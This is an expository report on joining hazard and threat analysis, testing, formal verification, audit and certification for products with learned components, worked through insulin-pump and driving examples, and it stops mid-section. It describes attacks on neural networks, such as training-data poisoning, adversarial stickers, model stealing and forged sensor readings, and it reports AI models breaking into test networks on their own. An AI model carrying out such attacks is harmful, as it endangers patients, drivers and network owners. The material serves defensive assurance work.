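# Combining threat analysis, risk analysis, formal verification and certification for AI-based systems

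## The six activities and what each hands to the next

An AI-based system is a product or service in which a learned component, usually a neural network, performs at least one function. The component's behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Driver-assistance systems, medical pumps and aircraft collision-avoidance units can all contain such a component. Before releasing such a product, the maker may have to take it through six activities: threat analysis, risk assessment, testing, formal verification, audit and certification. These activities developed in separate professions, mostly for products with no learned parts, and each profession has its own definitions, rating scales and standards of proof. Combining the activities means using the results of one as input to another. A danger found early in the design leads to a requirement, the product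 is checked against that requirement, and the resulting evidence is used to decide whether the product may go on sale.

An insulin pump is a simple example. People with type 1 diabetes can wear a sensor that measures their blood sugar every few minutes and a pump that delivers insulin. A controller works out each dose from the recent readings, and too large a dose can kill.

Researchers have tried a neural network as the controller. According to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), 15 adults each wore a pump controlled by the network for 20 hours and one with an advanced conventional controller for the same time. Blood sugar stayed in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the conventional controller. The network needed about a sixth of the computation, which matters in a device with a small processor.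 But the network controlled dosing for only 300 hours in total, so a fault that caused an overdose once in a thousand hours would probably have gone unseen. A maker who wanted to sell this pump would also need other kinds of evidence.

### From a threat to a certificate

A threat is a way an attacker could compromise the system or use it to cause harm. The threat analyst starts from a description of the pump, its radio links and its data, and works out what an attacker could do at each point. For example, an attacker might forge the sensor's readings or insert false records into the network's training data.

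A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, with or without an attacker. For example, the pump might keep delivering insulin when the wearer's blood sugar is already low. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard known as ISO 14971, distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a hazardous situation, which is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood or, for an attack, how feasible the attack is. The risk assessor rates the hazards and threats and decides which ones the design must reduce. Engineers then write safety requirements for those, often with an integrity level that sets how rigorously a function must be developed and checked. These levels are called SIL in general industry, ASIL in cars and DAL in aviation.

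Testing and formal verification both depend on the quality of those requirements. A tester runs the pump, or a simulation of it, on chosen readings and records the doses. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a specification for every input in a stated set. For example, it could prove that the dose is zero for every history of readings that ends below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the usual lower limit of the target range. Neither is possible if the requirement is only that the pump be "safe". *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), a process guide from the US research organisation MITRE, therefore says that every requirement should be testable, as should the estimated harm and likelihood of each risk.

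An auditor then examines the maker's records, or the pump itself, against stated criteria, and a certification body decides whether to issue a formal statement that the pump meets its requirements.

| Activity | Question | What goes in | What comes out | Where it grew up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | How could an adversary compromise the system or turn it to harm? | Design, interfaces, data flows, assumptions about attackers | Threats, with ratings of impact and feasibility | Cybersecurity |
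| Risk assessment | Which harms are serious and likely enough to need reducing? | Intended use, foreseeable misuse, hazards, threats | Ranked risks, which lead to safety requirements and integrity levels | Safety engineering |
| Testing | How does the product behave on these inputs? | Requirements, test inputs, a working version | Measurements and observed failures | Measurement and software engineering |
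| Formal verification | Does the specification hold for every input in a stated set? | A precise specification, a mathematical model of the system | A proof, a counterexample, or no answer in the time available | Logic and computer science |
| Audit | How far does the system or organisation meet the stated criteria? | Criteria, records of the earlier work | Findings | Accounting and quality management |
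| Certification | Does the evidence justify a formal statement of conformity? | Audit findings, test reports, other evidence | A certificate with a stated scope, or a refusal | Product standards and trade |

Results also feed back into earlier activities. A counterexample may show that a requirement was wrong, and a failed test may point to a hazard that nobody had listed.

The last column matters more than it may seem. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a paper from the British standards body BSI, links the structured methods of risk analysis to the growth of aviation and aerospace and to worries about nuclear power stations. One of these methods, fault tree analysis, works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The vocabulary of certification grew from standards for traditional manufactured goods. In all these settings, people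 had documented what each part was for.

### Terms that people confuse

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as preventing the environment, often an adversary in it, from harming the system. A network that overdoses children because it was trained only on data from adults has a safety problem. Forged sensor readings are a security problem, though they may cause the same overdose. Khlaaf therefore allows that a threat can count as a type of hazard.

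A system can also meet its specification and still do harm. In Khlaaf's example, the designers of an automated car want it to take up the correct lane before a turn, so they make that a requirement. A separate safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit.

Risk assessment is a bounded analysis that identifies, evaluates and reports the risks of a system. Risk management is the continuing process around it. In ISO 14971, that process starts with risk analysis and evaluation, then moves to control measures and a judgement on the remaining risk. It continues after the sale, when the manufacturer must collect and review information from production and use. The standard requires the manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not prescribe an acceptable level.

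Engineers and certifiers define verification and validation differently, so they can each call a pump "verified" and mean different things. To an engineer, verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is the right one. If the specification sets the wrong blood sugar target, a pump that reliably holds blood sugar at that target passes verification but fails validation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard for certifiers, defines verification as confirming that a claim is true, typically a claim about results already obtained, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible.

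An audit gathers information and evaluates how far an object meets stated requirements. It may find that the object does not meet them, and it need not lead to a public statement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary distinguishes internal audits, which an organisation carries out on itself, from external audits, which customers or independent bodies carry out. Certification is narrower. ISO/IEC defines it as a third party's statement, issued after a review and a decision, that the object has met the requirements. When the maker issues such a statement about its own product, it is called a "declaration". Neither statement is in itself a legal guarantee.

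### The chain for conventional software

Suppose the pump's controller is an ordinary program. The hazard is insulin delivery during low blood sugar. A safety engineer derives the requirement that the pump must deliver nothing when the reading is below 70. A programmer writes a line of code that sets the dose to zero for those readings. A tester enters 69, 70 and 71 and checks the dose each time. Anyone who doubts the test can trace it back to the code, the requirement and the hazard.

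Engineers call this property traceability, and aviation has the strictest version. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five levels of rigour. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), the top level covers software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, and requires links in both directions between system requirements, two layers of software requirements and the source code. Every requirement must lead to code and a test, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly, because nobody can say what it is for.

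The chain matters so much because software does not wear out. A manufacturer can measure the rate at which a valve fails, but software fails systematically. A design fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions return, until someone changes the design. Safety engineers therefore put little trust in a measured failure rate for software and, as Khlaaf describes, apply more rigorous techniques as the integrity level rises. This approach makes sense only if the way people design and build a program determines what it does.

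Schlathölter (2026) points out in *ReqToCode* that, in real projects, the links are usually kept in documents separate from the software and become outdated without anyone noticing as requirements, code and tests change independently. The classical chain is therefore partly an ideal, and a comparison with learned components should not assume that every conventional product achieves it.

### Where learning breaks the chain

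If the controller uses a neural network, it no longer has a line of code that sets the dose to zero. The network may well give no insulin at a reading of 69, but that behaviour is the joint effect of all its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret these weights, which limits any direct link from a requirement to its implementation. The backward check is also harder, because an auditor can find a surplus line of code but not a surplus weight. The weights that produce the wanted behaviour can also produce unwanted behaviour that goes unnoticed.

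The requirement may be missing. Engineers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write the rule, and the training data then take its place. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) quotes the slogan "data is the new specification". Data are a poor substitute in one respect, because they show what to do only in the recorded cases.

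The link from code to test is also harder to make for a neural network. A network that reads two hours of blood sugar at five-minute intervals receives 24 numbers. If each can take 300 values, there are more than 10^59 possible histories, too many to test. Conventional programs can also have too many inputs to test, but their code shows where behaviour changes, so a tester can justify a small sample, such as 69, 70 and 71 for a threshold of 70. A network gives the tester no such guidance. Software engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised, to find parts that no test has reached. In a neural network every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can score 100%, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe.

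Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. An engineer can carefully choose and document the architecture, data and training method, and still not know from those documents what the pump will do at 69. For such a model, rigorous development is therefore no longer a good substitute for a measured failure rate.

Some links still hold, because the pump as a whole has ordinary requirements and most of its software is ordinary code. That code still needs the classical methods, since errors in it can spread to the learned part. Khlaaf cites a case in which an invalid number in the software around a model caused uncontrolled acceleration. Engineers can also place the old line of code after the network, so that a reading below 70 blocks the dose whatever dose the network outputs. This restores a traceable link for that one hazard,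 but it does not prevent a dose that is too large at a reading of 150.

Sometimes an older algorithm can stand in for the missing requirement. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of trials, describes a later insulin controller in which a very small network replaces a conventional algorithm. On recorded data, 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and the two did not differ when blood sugar was below 70. Such agreement can be checked, but it was only observed, not enforced by the code, and the remaining 1% of doses could differ by more. In the first aviation example that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, Collins Aerospace similarly replaced a heavy computation with a compact network to recommend cruising altitudes, and the US Federal Aviation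 Administration agreed on a way to show compliance. The company had deliberately chosen a low-criticality function that only advises the pilot. Neither case helps much with a camera that has to recognise pedestrians, because no earlier algorithm defines the right answer for that task.

The *Concept Paper*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), keeps requirements at the level of the whole system and adds "learning assurance" for the learned part. The applicant must show that the data are correct and representative, that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the model performs well enough on unseen data. EASA currently does not accept learned components at the two highest levels of criticality, which suggests that it does not yet consider this evidence equal to the classical chain.

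### Why join the activities, and why hesitate

People who want one process for all six activities give two reasons. The first is that specialists working separately can miss dangers that involve more than one field. Khlaaf argues that AI developers borrow techniques without their limits because specialists work in silos and safety and security practitioners leave some of their knowledge unspoken. In the pump, a security analyst may know that an attacker can forge a plausible run of readings, and a safety engineer may know which doses are lethal, while nobody asks how the network responds to those readings. Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025), in *AI Security Assurance*, criticise current approaches for often treating robustness to attack, explainability or data integrity in isolation, without an end-to-end process. Their own framework is still conceptual.

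The other reason is repeated work. Threat analysts and risk assessors both need a description of the pump, its users and the possible injuries, and both rate what could go wrong. ISO 14971 already covers risks from data and system security, so a manufacturer with a separate security process may well analyse the same forged reading twice and rate it on two different scales.

The main reason for doubt is that the activities have different standards of proof. A threat rating is largely expert judgement, and Khlaaf cites literature that finds such scores subjective. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error as the probability of meeting an input in use that the network gets wrong. Testers can only estimate this from a sample, and the estimate depends on knowing how likely each input is in use. A formal proof covers every input in its stated set without sampling, but it applies to a model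 of the pump and doesn't cover inputs outside the set. An auditor reports how far the maker has met the criteria, and a certifier has to make a yes-or-no decision from all these results. It is not obvious how to combine a "medium" threat, an estimated failure rate of one in ten thousand and a theorem into a single conclusion.

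## Analysing hazards, threats and risk together

A safety engineer and a security analyst can study the same diagram of an insulin pump and produce different lists of problems. Forged sensor readings probably appear on both lists, but each list also has entries that the other lacks. Combining their work requires deciding how to search for problems and then how to rate them, and the searches are much easier to combine than the ratings.

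### Finding hazards with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a control problem. It is based on the premise that an accident can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded in flight. This was normal, but the software requirements did not account for it, so the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

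*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller example, an insulin pump with a learned controller. A glucose meter sends a reading to a phone app every five minutes. The app passes the reading to a machine-learning engine in the cloud, which predicts the dose and sends it back through the phone to the pump.

The STPA analyst first lists the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders cannot accept. Here they include injury to the wearer and a leak of medical records. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. One hazard is that the system delivers insulin while blood sugar is below 70. "Meter failure" is not a hazard because it is only one possible cause, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the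 system must not deliver insulin while blood sugar is below 70".

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of what each part controls and what feedback it receives. The dose engine sends commands to the pump, the pump acts on the body, and the meter returns readings. The wearer is above the engine in the diagram and can suspend delivery, and a doctor sets the limits. Each controller works from a "process model", its current picture of the thing it controls. The engine's process model is an estimate of the wearer's blood sugar. Drawing the diagram can already expose a flaw, for example that the wearer has a stop button but no display of the coming dose.

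The analyst then looks for ways each command could be unsafe. A command may be missing when the system needs it or given when it does harm. It may also come at the wrong time, come in the wrong order, stop too soon or last too long. For the pump, one unsafe control action is a dose command given while blood sugar is below 70.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. Suppose the phone loses its connection during a meal and later resends an old, high reading. The engine calculates the right dose for that reading and the pump delivers it exactly. Nothing has broken, but the wearer's blood sugar has since fallen. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) traces the lander's crash in the same way, from the vibrating legs to a false touchdown signal, a wrong process model and finally the command to disable the thrusters.

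A learned component fits into the diagram like any other controller, but the analyst can say less about it because nobody can read its rule from the weights. The analyst can write the scenario "the engine commands a dose at 69 after an unusual run of readings", but the diagram does not show which runs cause this. The analyst needs testing or formal verification to find them.

### Adding an adversary

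STPA-Sec is a variant of STPA that also considers attackers as possible causes of hazards. As Hallajiyan and colleagues describe it, the analyst still identifies losses, hazards and control actions, then works out when each action would be unsafe and which constraints would prevent the loss. The hazards stay the same, but there are more scenarios that could lead to them. For example, a high reading may be false because someone intercepted the Bluetooth link between the meter and the phone, took over the phone, altered the traffic to the cloud, or disturbed the meter with electromagnetic interference.

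A device maker knows the treatment well enough to do the early steps, but the later ones need cybersecurity expertise. Medical systems are especially difficult because the same app may accept several brands of meter, each with its own weaknesses, and patients often assemble the final system at home. Hallajiyan and colleagues built a tool, SAMD, that searches public vulnerability databases and uses language models to write attack scenarios. In a test on five medical devices, all the underlying technologies it identified were correct, but only 63.2% of the vulnerabilities it retrieved were, so a specialist would still have to check the list.

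Threat modelling starts instead from the assets, the things worth protecting. For the pump, these include readings, dose commands, medical records, training data and the model. The analyst draws how data flow between the parts and marks every point where an outsider could get in. Together these points form the attack surface. The analyst then checks each point against a catalogue of known attacks.

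STRIDE is a common threat catalogue for ordinary software, named after spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. On the link between meter and phone, an attacker could pose as the meter (spoofing), change a reading (tampering) or jam the signal (denial of service). In *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, Czekster (2025) considers STRIDE suitable for early design because it prompts developers to think about how they would attack their own product.

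Learned components need further entries. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, report a list from draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in 2025:

- In data poisoning, an attacker plants false records in the training data.
- In model evasion, an attacker crafts an input that the network gets wrong.
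- In model inversion or stealing, an attacker recovers training data, or the model itself, from the outputs.
- The list also has data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift. Engineers know some of these as ordinary quality faults, but an adversary can bring them about on purpose.

Mitra and colleagues concentrate on attacks that feed false data to a model in use, which they consider the easiest to carry out and the hardest to detect. In earlier work they examined 15 medical devices with learned components and found 11 vulnerable to such attacks, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. They also cite a study of adverse events reported to the FDA for such devices, in which more than 80% of the events involved data that was missing or wrong at the point of capture. Accidents and attacks can therefore both reach the model through its input data, which is a good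 practical reason to search for both on one diagram.

The table shows what a careful analyst would probably find in the pump with each method.

| Problem | STPA | STPA-Sec | Threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone resends an old reading after losing its connection | Found | Found | Missed, unless an attacker causes it |
| The engine learned from adults and overdoses a child | Found | Found | Missed |
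| An attacker forges readings over Bluetooth | Appears only as a wrong reading | Found | Found |
| An attacker alters the training records | Appears only as a faulty dose engine | Found, if the diagram includes training | Found |
| An attacker copies the model and sells it | Missed, unless the maker lists it as a loss | Missed, unless the maker lists it as a loss | Found |

### Rating a hazard and rating a threat

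The car industry rates hazards and threats under separate standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, through hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity, through threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

A HARA rates three factors. Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, which includes fatal ones. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, from E1 (very rarely) to E4 (more than 10% of operating time). Controllability runs from C1, where nearly every driver could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could. A table in the standard converts the three classes into an integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. The level depends on the sum of the three class numbers, where 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. If the sum is below 7, ordinary quality management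 is enough.

Suppose a driver-assistance system fails to see a stationary lorry on a motorway in heavy rain. The crash could kill (severity S3), and few drivers would react in time (controllability C3). If the car spends between 1% and 10% of its operating time in such conditions, exposure is E3. The sum is 9, so the function needs ASIL C. It would need ASIL D in a country where such conditions make up more than 10% of operating time (E4), and ASIL B where they make up less than 1% (E2).

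Suppose instead that the weather is fine, but someone has stuck a printed pattern on the back of the lorry that causes the network to classify the road as empty. Severity and controllability are the same as before. Such patterns are very rare in ordinary traffic, so an analyst who applies the exposure classes literally would choose E1, which gives ASIL A, or E0 ("incredible"), for which the standard requires no ASIL.

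A TARA of the same pattern combines the impact, from negligible to severe, with the feasibility of the attack, from very low to high. An example scheme in an annex to ISO/SAE 21434 assigns points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack needs. Up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The pattern might need an expert (6 points), up to a month (4) and moderately good access to the lorry (4), but only public knowledge and standard equipment (0 each). The total is 14, so feasibility is medium. With a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of 4 out of 5. The TARA thus gives the second-highest risk value to a crash that gets the lowest integrity level in the hazard analysis.

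The two severity scales correspond, since the cybersecurity standard takes its grades of physical harm from ISO 26262. The difference comes from exposure. Suppose a network misreads one scene in ten million, and a car meets a thousand distinct scenes an hour. By chance alone, the network would misread a scene once in 10,000 hours of driving on average. An attacker who knows one of the bad scenes can cause a misreading whenever that scene can be set up, so the risk depends on how often someone attacks and how often the attack works, rather than on the one-in-ten-million rate.

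Rarity still matters a little, because the attacker first has to find a bad scene. Random search would take ten million tries on average, which is less than three hours with a copy of the network and a simulator that runs a thousand scenes a second. Without a copy, it could take far longer. The attacker can also choose when to attack, for example on a blind bend, so a controllability class that assumes an average situation may also be too optimistic.

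Some researchers convert the scales by giving attacks a probability. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) uses attack-fault trees, which combine random failures and deliberate attacks in one diagram. In its teaching example, a drone can crash into a person because of a damaged rotor (probability 0.7), a miscalculation (0.2) or lost messages (0.5). If these are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.88. An attacker can cause the lost messages by flooding the drone's network. For such attacks, the paper uses a public score that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a known software vulnerability within a year of its disclosure.

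This gives a single number, but only by leaving out who the attacker is. Pekaric and colleagues omit attacker profiles because experts have to write them by hand and an inaccurate profile can create false confidence. The score is also an average over everyone who uses the vulnerable software, so it is a poor guide to the risk for one drone that somebody particularly wants to crash. The conversion also depends mainly on databases of published software vulnerabilities, which generally have no entries for the blind spots of a particular neural network.

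### Five limitations of a driving network

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, ran a HARA and a TARA side by side on the camera perception of a self-driving car. They began with a shared description of the system, which takes in camera images and passes a list of objects or a labelled image to the planning software. They then derived hazards and threats from each of five known limitations of neural networks. The table gives a selection, with the paper's reasons for the feasibility ratings.

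| Limitation | Hazard | Threat | Feasibility of attack | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The network misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | Someone places an unfamiliar object in front of the car | Medium: rare input | High |
| Efficiency | Late perception delays braking or steering | Rapidly changing scenes slow the network down | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium |
| Explainability | Engineers cannot find hidden failure modes | Misclassifications go unnoticed because nobody can trace decisions | Medium: traceability gap | Medium |
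| Plausibility | False obstacles trigger wrong manoeuvres | Someone inserts an object that makes no sense in the scene | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium |
| Robustness | Crafted inputs cause a crash or a missed detection | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High |
| Robustness | As above | Someone plants manipulated images in the training data | High: easy injection | High |

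The comparison showed that the same weakness can matter more for security than for safety, which neither procedure shows alone. Pavlitska and colleagues considered implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, a fairly minor safety problem but a larger security one, because an attacker could use them to mislead the car without triggering its usual safety responses. They considered poor generalisation and poor robustness serious for both safety and security.

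Pavlitska and colleagues rate two of the generalisation threats as medium in feasibility because the input is rare. This reason is harder to accept because it brings an exposure argument into a TARA. An unfamiliar object is rare on the road, but an attacker can build one from cardboard, and its rarity is what makes it useful. Medium may still be the right rating, since the attacker has to get the object in front of a particular car and may not know in advance which objects the network will miss. These reasons concern the attacker's work, as does "needs physical proximity" in the sticker case.

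The slip makes no difference to the outcome in this study, because high impact and medium feasibility already give a high risk. It could matter in other cases. Two of the efficiency threats have medium impact, but the one with medium feasibility gets a medium risk and a decision to reduce it, while the one with low feasibility gets a low risk, which the researchers accept and monitor. An analyst who took "rare" to mean "low" could therefore accept the risk of an attack that is easy to carry out.

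Other ratings depend on assumptions that change from row to row. The HARA assumes that a driver may be able to regain control after implausible outputs, but that there is no driver to fall back on when inputs are crafted. These assumptions cannot both hold for the same car in the same mode. The study also sets aside the training pipeline because the five limitations do not directly affect it. Yet it rates the poisoning of training data as easy, when the difficulty depends mostly on who can write to that pipeline.

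Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. The study is therefore better evidence that the two procedures can share a system description than that any particular rating is right.

### One analysis or two

Khlaaf would put threat modelling inside a larger safety assessment, which can treat threats as one kind of hazard. An analyst who does only threat modelling can miss harm that the system causes without an attacker, such as an overdose. Khlaaf wants threat models for attacks on a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, including attacks that manipulate a model into doing harm. Analysts would use the results to update the list of hazards.

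Khlaaf argues against some borrowed methods. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each part of a product can fail and traces the effects. It suits parts that fail at random, such as valves, but not learned components, whose failures are systematic. It also does not cover harm that arises from how parts interact. Khlaaf also objects to DREAD and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), two schemes for scoring security weaknesses. They are subjective, and they measure the severity and likelihood of individual vulnerabilities without modelling threats to the design as a whole. Even an accurately scored list of bugs in the pump's app would not show that the dose engine accepts any reading it receives without checking it.

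The objection to FMEA is strong, and Leveson and Thomas reach it independently. They point out that separate analyses of the parts can be added up only if the parts behave independently and act the same alone as together. The proposal to absorb threat modelling has a weakness in how threats would be rated, though. Khlaaf rates a hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity, but leaves open how to determine the probability. A threat rated this way would also need a probability, which is the same problem as with the sticker on the lorry.

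Pavlitska and colleagues prefer to run the two procedures in parallel and compare the results. They chose HARA and TARA because the main automotive standards already require both. The car industry has long combined such methods. Czekster's timeline includes SAHARA, which joined STRIDE to the HARA in 2015, and TARA+, a 2019 method for automated driving. Keeping two ratings also avoids a false conversion between them. But it duplicates work, and someone still has to decide what to do when the ratings disagree. Pavlitska and colleagues compare the ratings in prose and give no rule for that decision.

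Leveson and Thomas argue for analysing safety and security with one system-theoretic method, because they see both as properties that emerge from the way a system's parts interact. The analyst decides at the start which losses to include, but the control structure and the search for unsafe control actions stay the same whatever the choice. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, present the same view and count intentional losses as part of safety. Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, along with others. They advocate the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence.

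Analysts can use STPA-Sec to find where a false reading from a medical device would do harm, but not to work out how someone could forge one with a particular brand of meter. For that, Hallajiyan and colleagues had to add vulnerability databases and known attack steps, both of which come from threat modelling. STPA-Sec also produces no integrity level, so a car maker would still need a HARA.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) shows that STPA and HARA can be combined without much difficulty. The paper links each unsafe control action to hazards, losses and a measure of risk, and uses the result to generate tests, including 1,880 simulated runs at a T-junction. But the method does not model an adversary, and it assumes that the car's perception can recognise a hazard when one is present, although Pavlitska and colleagues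 list five reasons why it may not.

None of these works tries all three arrangements on one product and counts what each finds, so any preference rests on argument. The arguments seem to favour searching for hazards and threats together but rating them separately. Both teams can use one control structure, and catalogues of attacks can supply scenarios that a safety engineer would not think of. The teams can also share the severity scale, but exposure and attack feasibility are better kept as two ratings, and a function that scores badly on either should get the stricter treatment. Searching together also shows early where safety and security requirements conflict.

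### When the attacker uses AI

Exposure changes slowly, because roads and weather do. Feasibility depends on the attacker's tools, and those have changed a great deal during 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests AI models on simulated company networks. In April, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into a much harder network, Zero Energy, on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

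The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports in its abstract that the models found routes into a network where nobody had planted one. This should concern anyone who relies on threat modelling, because the network had already gone through threat modelling and a security design review.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The target was also a company network rather than an insulin pump or a car. Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category.

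The safeguards may offer less protection than they seem to, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute does not assume that open-weight models will match the most recent advances in the leading models as quickly.

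The points scheme in ISO/SAE 21434, which was written for cars but also works for the pump, shows how much this can change a rating. Suppose an attacker wants to enter the manufacturer's network and alter the training records. In 2025, an analyst might have assumed an expert (6 points) working for up to six months (17), with no points for the other factors. The total of 23 means low feasibility. If an AI agent lets a merely proficient person (3) do it within a day (0), the total is 3 and feasibility is high. With a severe impact, the risk value in the example matrix rises from 3 to 5, even though the pump is unchanged. This is an upper estimate, since an alert security team might still stop the agent. An AI agent makes less difference to the sticker on the lorry, because it does not get the attacker any closer to the lorry.

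AI cyber capability is growing so fast that occasional updates to a threat model look inadequate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute cut its estimate of how long models take to double the length of the cyber tasks they can complete, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Developing a car or a medical device takes years, so a feasibility rating from the design phase may be several doublings out of date when the product goes on sale. Czekster had already warned that a threat model can be obsolete by the time someone finishes updating it, and proposed generating threat models continuously while the system runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations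 to reassess their resilience now.

An easy first step is to write the date and the assumed attacker, including the attacker's AI tools, next to every feasibility rating. Anyone who repeats the analysis after release can then see which ratings rest on assumptions that no longer hold, and can keep the severity and exposure ratings unchanged unless the product or its use has changed.

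## Turning risks into requirements that can be tested or proved

A risk analysis produces a list of rated hazards and threats, which engineers cannot test or prove directly. They must turn each serious entry into a requirement on the whole product, then into a requirement on the learned component, and finally into a specification precise enough for a tester or a proof tool to check. Each step makes the statement more exact but leaves out part of the original goal.

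### From "do not hit pedestrians" to a property of a network

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets out most of these steps for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. A radar detects objects ahead, and a neural network decides from the camera image whether an object is a pedestrian. SMIRK brakes at full power if the object is a pedestrian and a collision is imminent. The table adds a plain goal at the top and, at the bottom, an example of a property that a proof tool could check, although Borg and colleagues relied on testing.

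| Level | Statement |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | Do not hit pedestrians |
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Requirement on the learned component | Identify pedestrians when the radar gives less than four seconds to impact, and reject false alarms that do not resemble the training data |
| Measurable targets | Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, and miss at most 7% within 50 metres |
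| Provable property | For each of 1,000 chosen images of pedestrians, still report a pedestrian if every pixel changes by up to 1% of its range |

The system requirement is already weaker than the goal, because a car that is too close to stop can only slow down before the impact. The words "only if" address a separate hazard that the team called ghost braking, in which the car brakes for a pedestrian who is not there. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot prevent it but can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK has missed.

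The requirement on the learned component covers only people whom the radar has detected, so the radar needs its own requirement. The learned component's requirement also covers only upright people, since the team did not design SMIRK for anyone sitting or lying on the road.

A 7% miss rate is an average over images, so it does not limit how often the network misses any one pedestrian. If the misses were independent, the network would miss the same person in five consecutive images only about once in 600,000 sequences. But if they all fell on the same people, the car would never brake for one pedestrian in 14. SMIRK therefore also requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the network miss a pedestrian in at most one image. This sets no limit on misses in the other 1% of sequences. The team took the 93% detection target from an example in AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring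 learned components, rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of accidents. They then checked the target in tests.

The provable property does not mention pedestrians. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call a network locally resilient at an input x if its output stays the same or similar for every input within a distance ε of x. This definition is exact because the distance between two images is calculated from their pixel values. But it covers only inputs close to images that someone has already labelled. Thick fog changes most pixels by far more than 1%, so a foggy version of the same scene is not covered. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a workshop report, criticises work on robust vision for this reason, since disturbances in practice come from rain, fog and altered scenes. A network that reports a pedestrian in every image would also satisfy the property, but it would make the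 vehicle brake when no one is there.

### Why control is easier to specify

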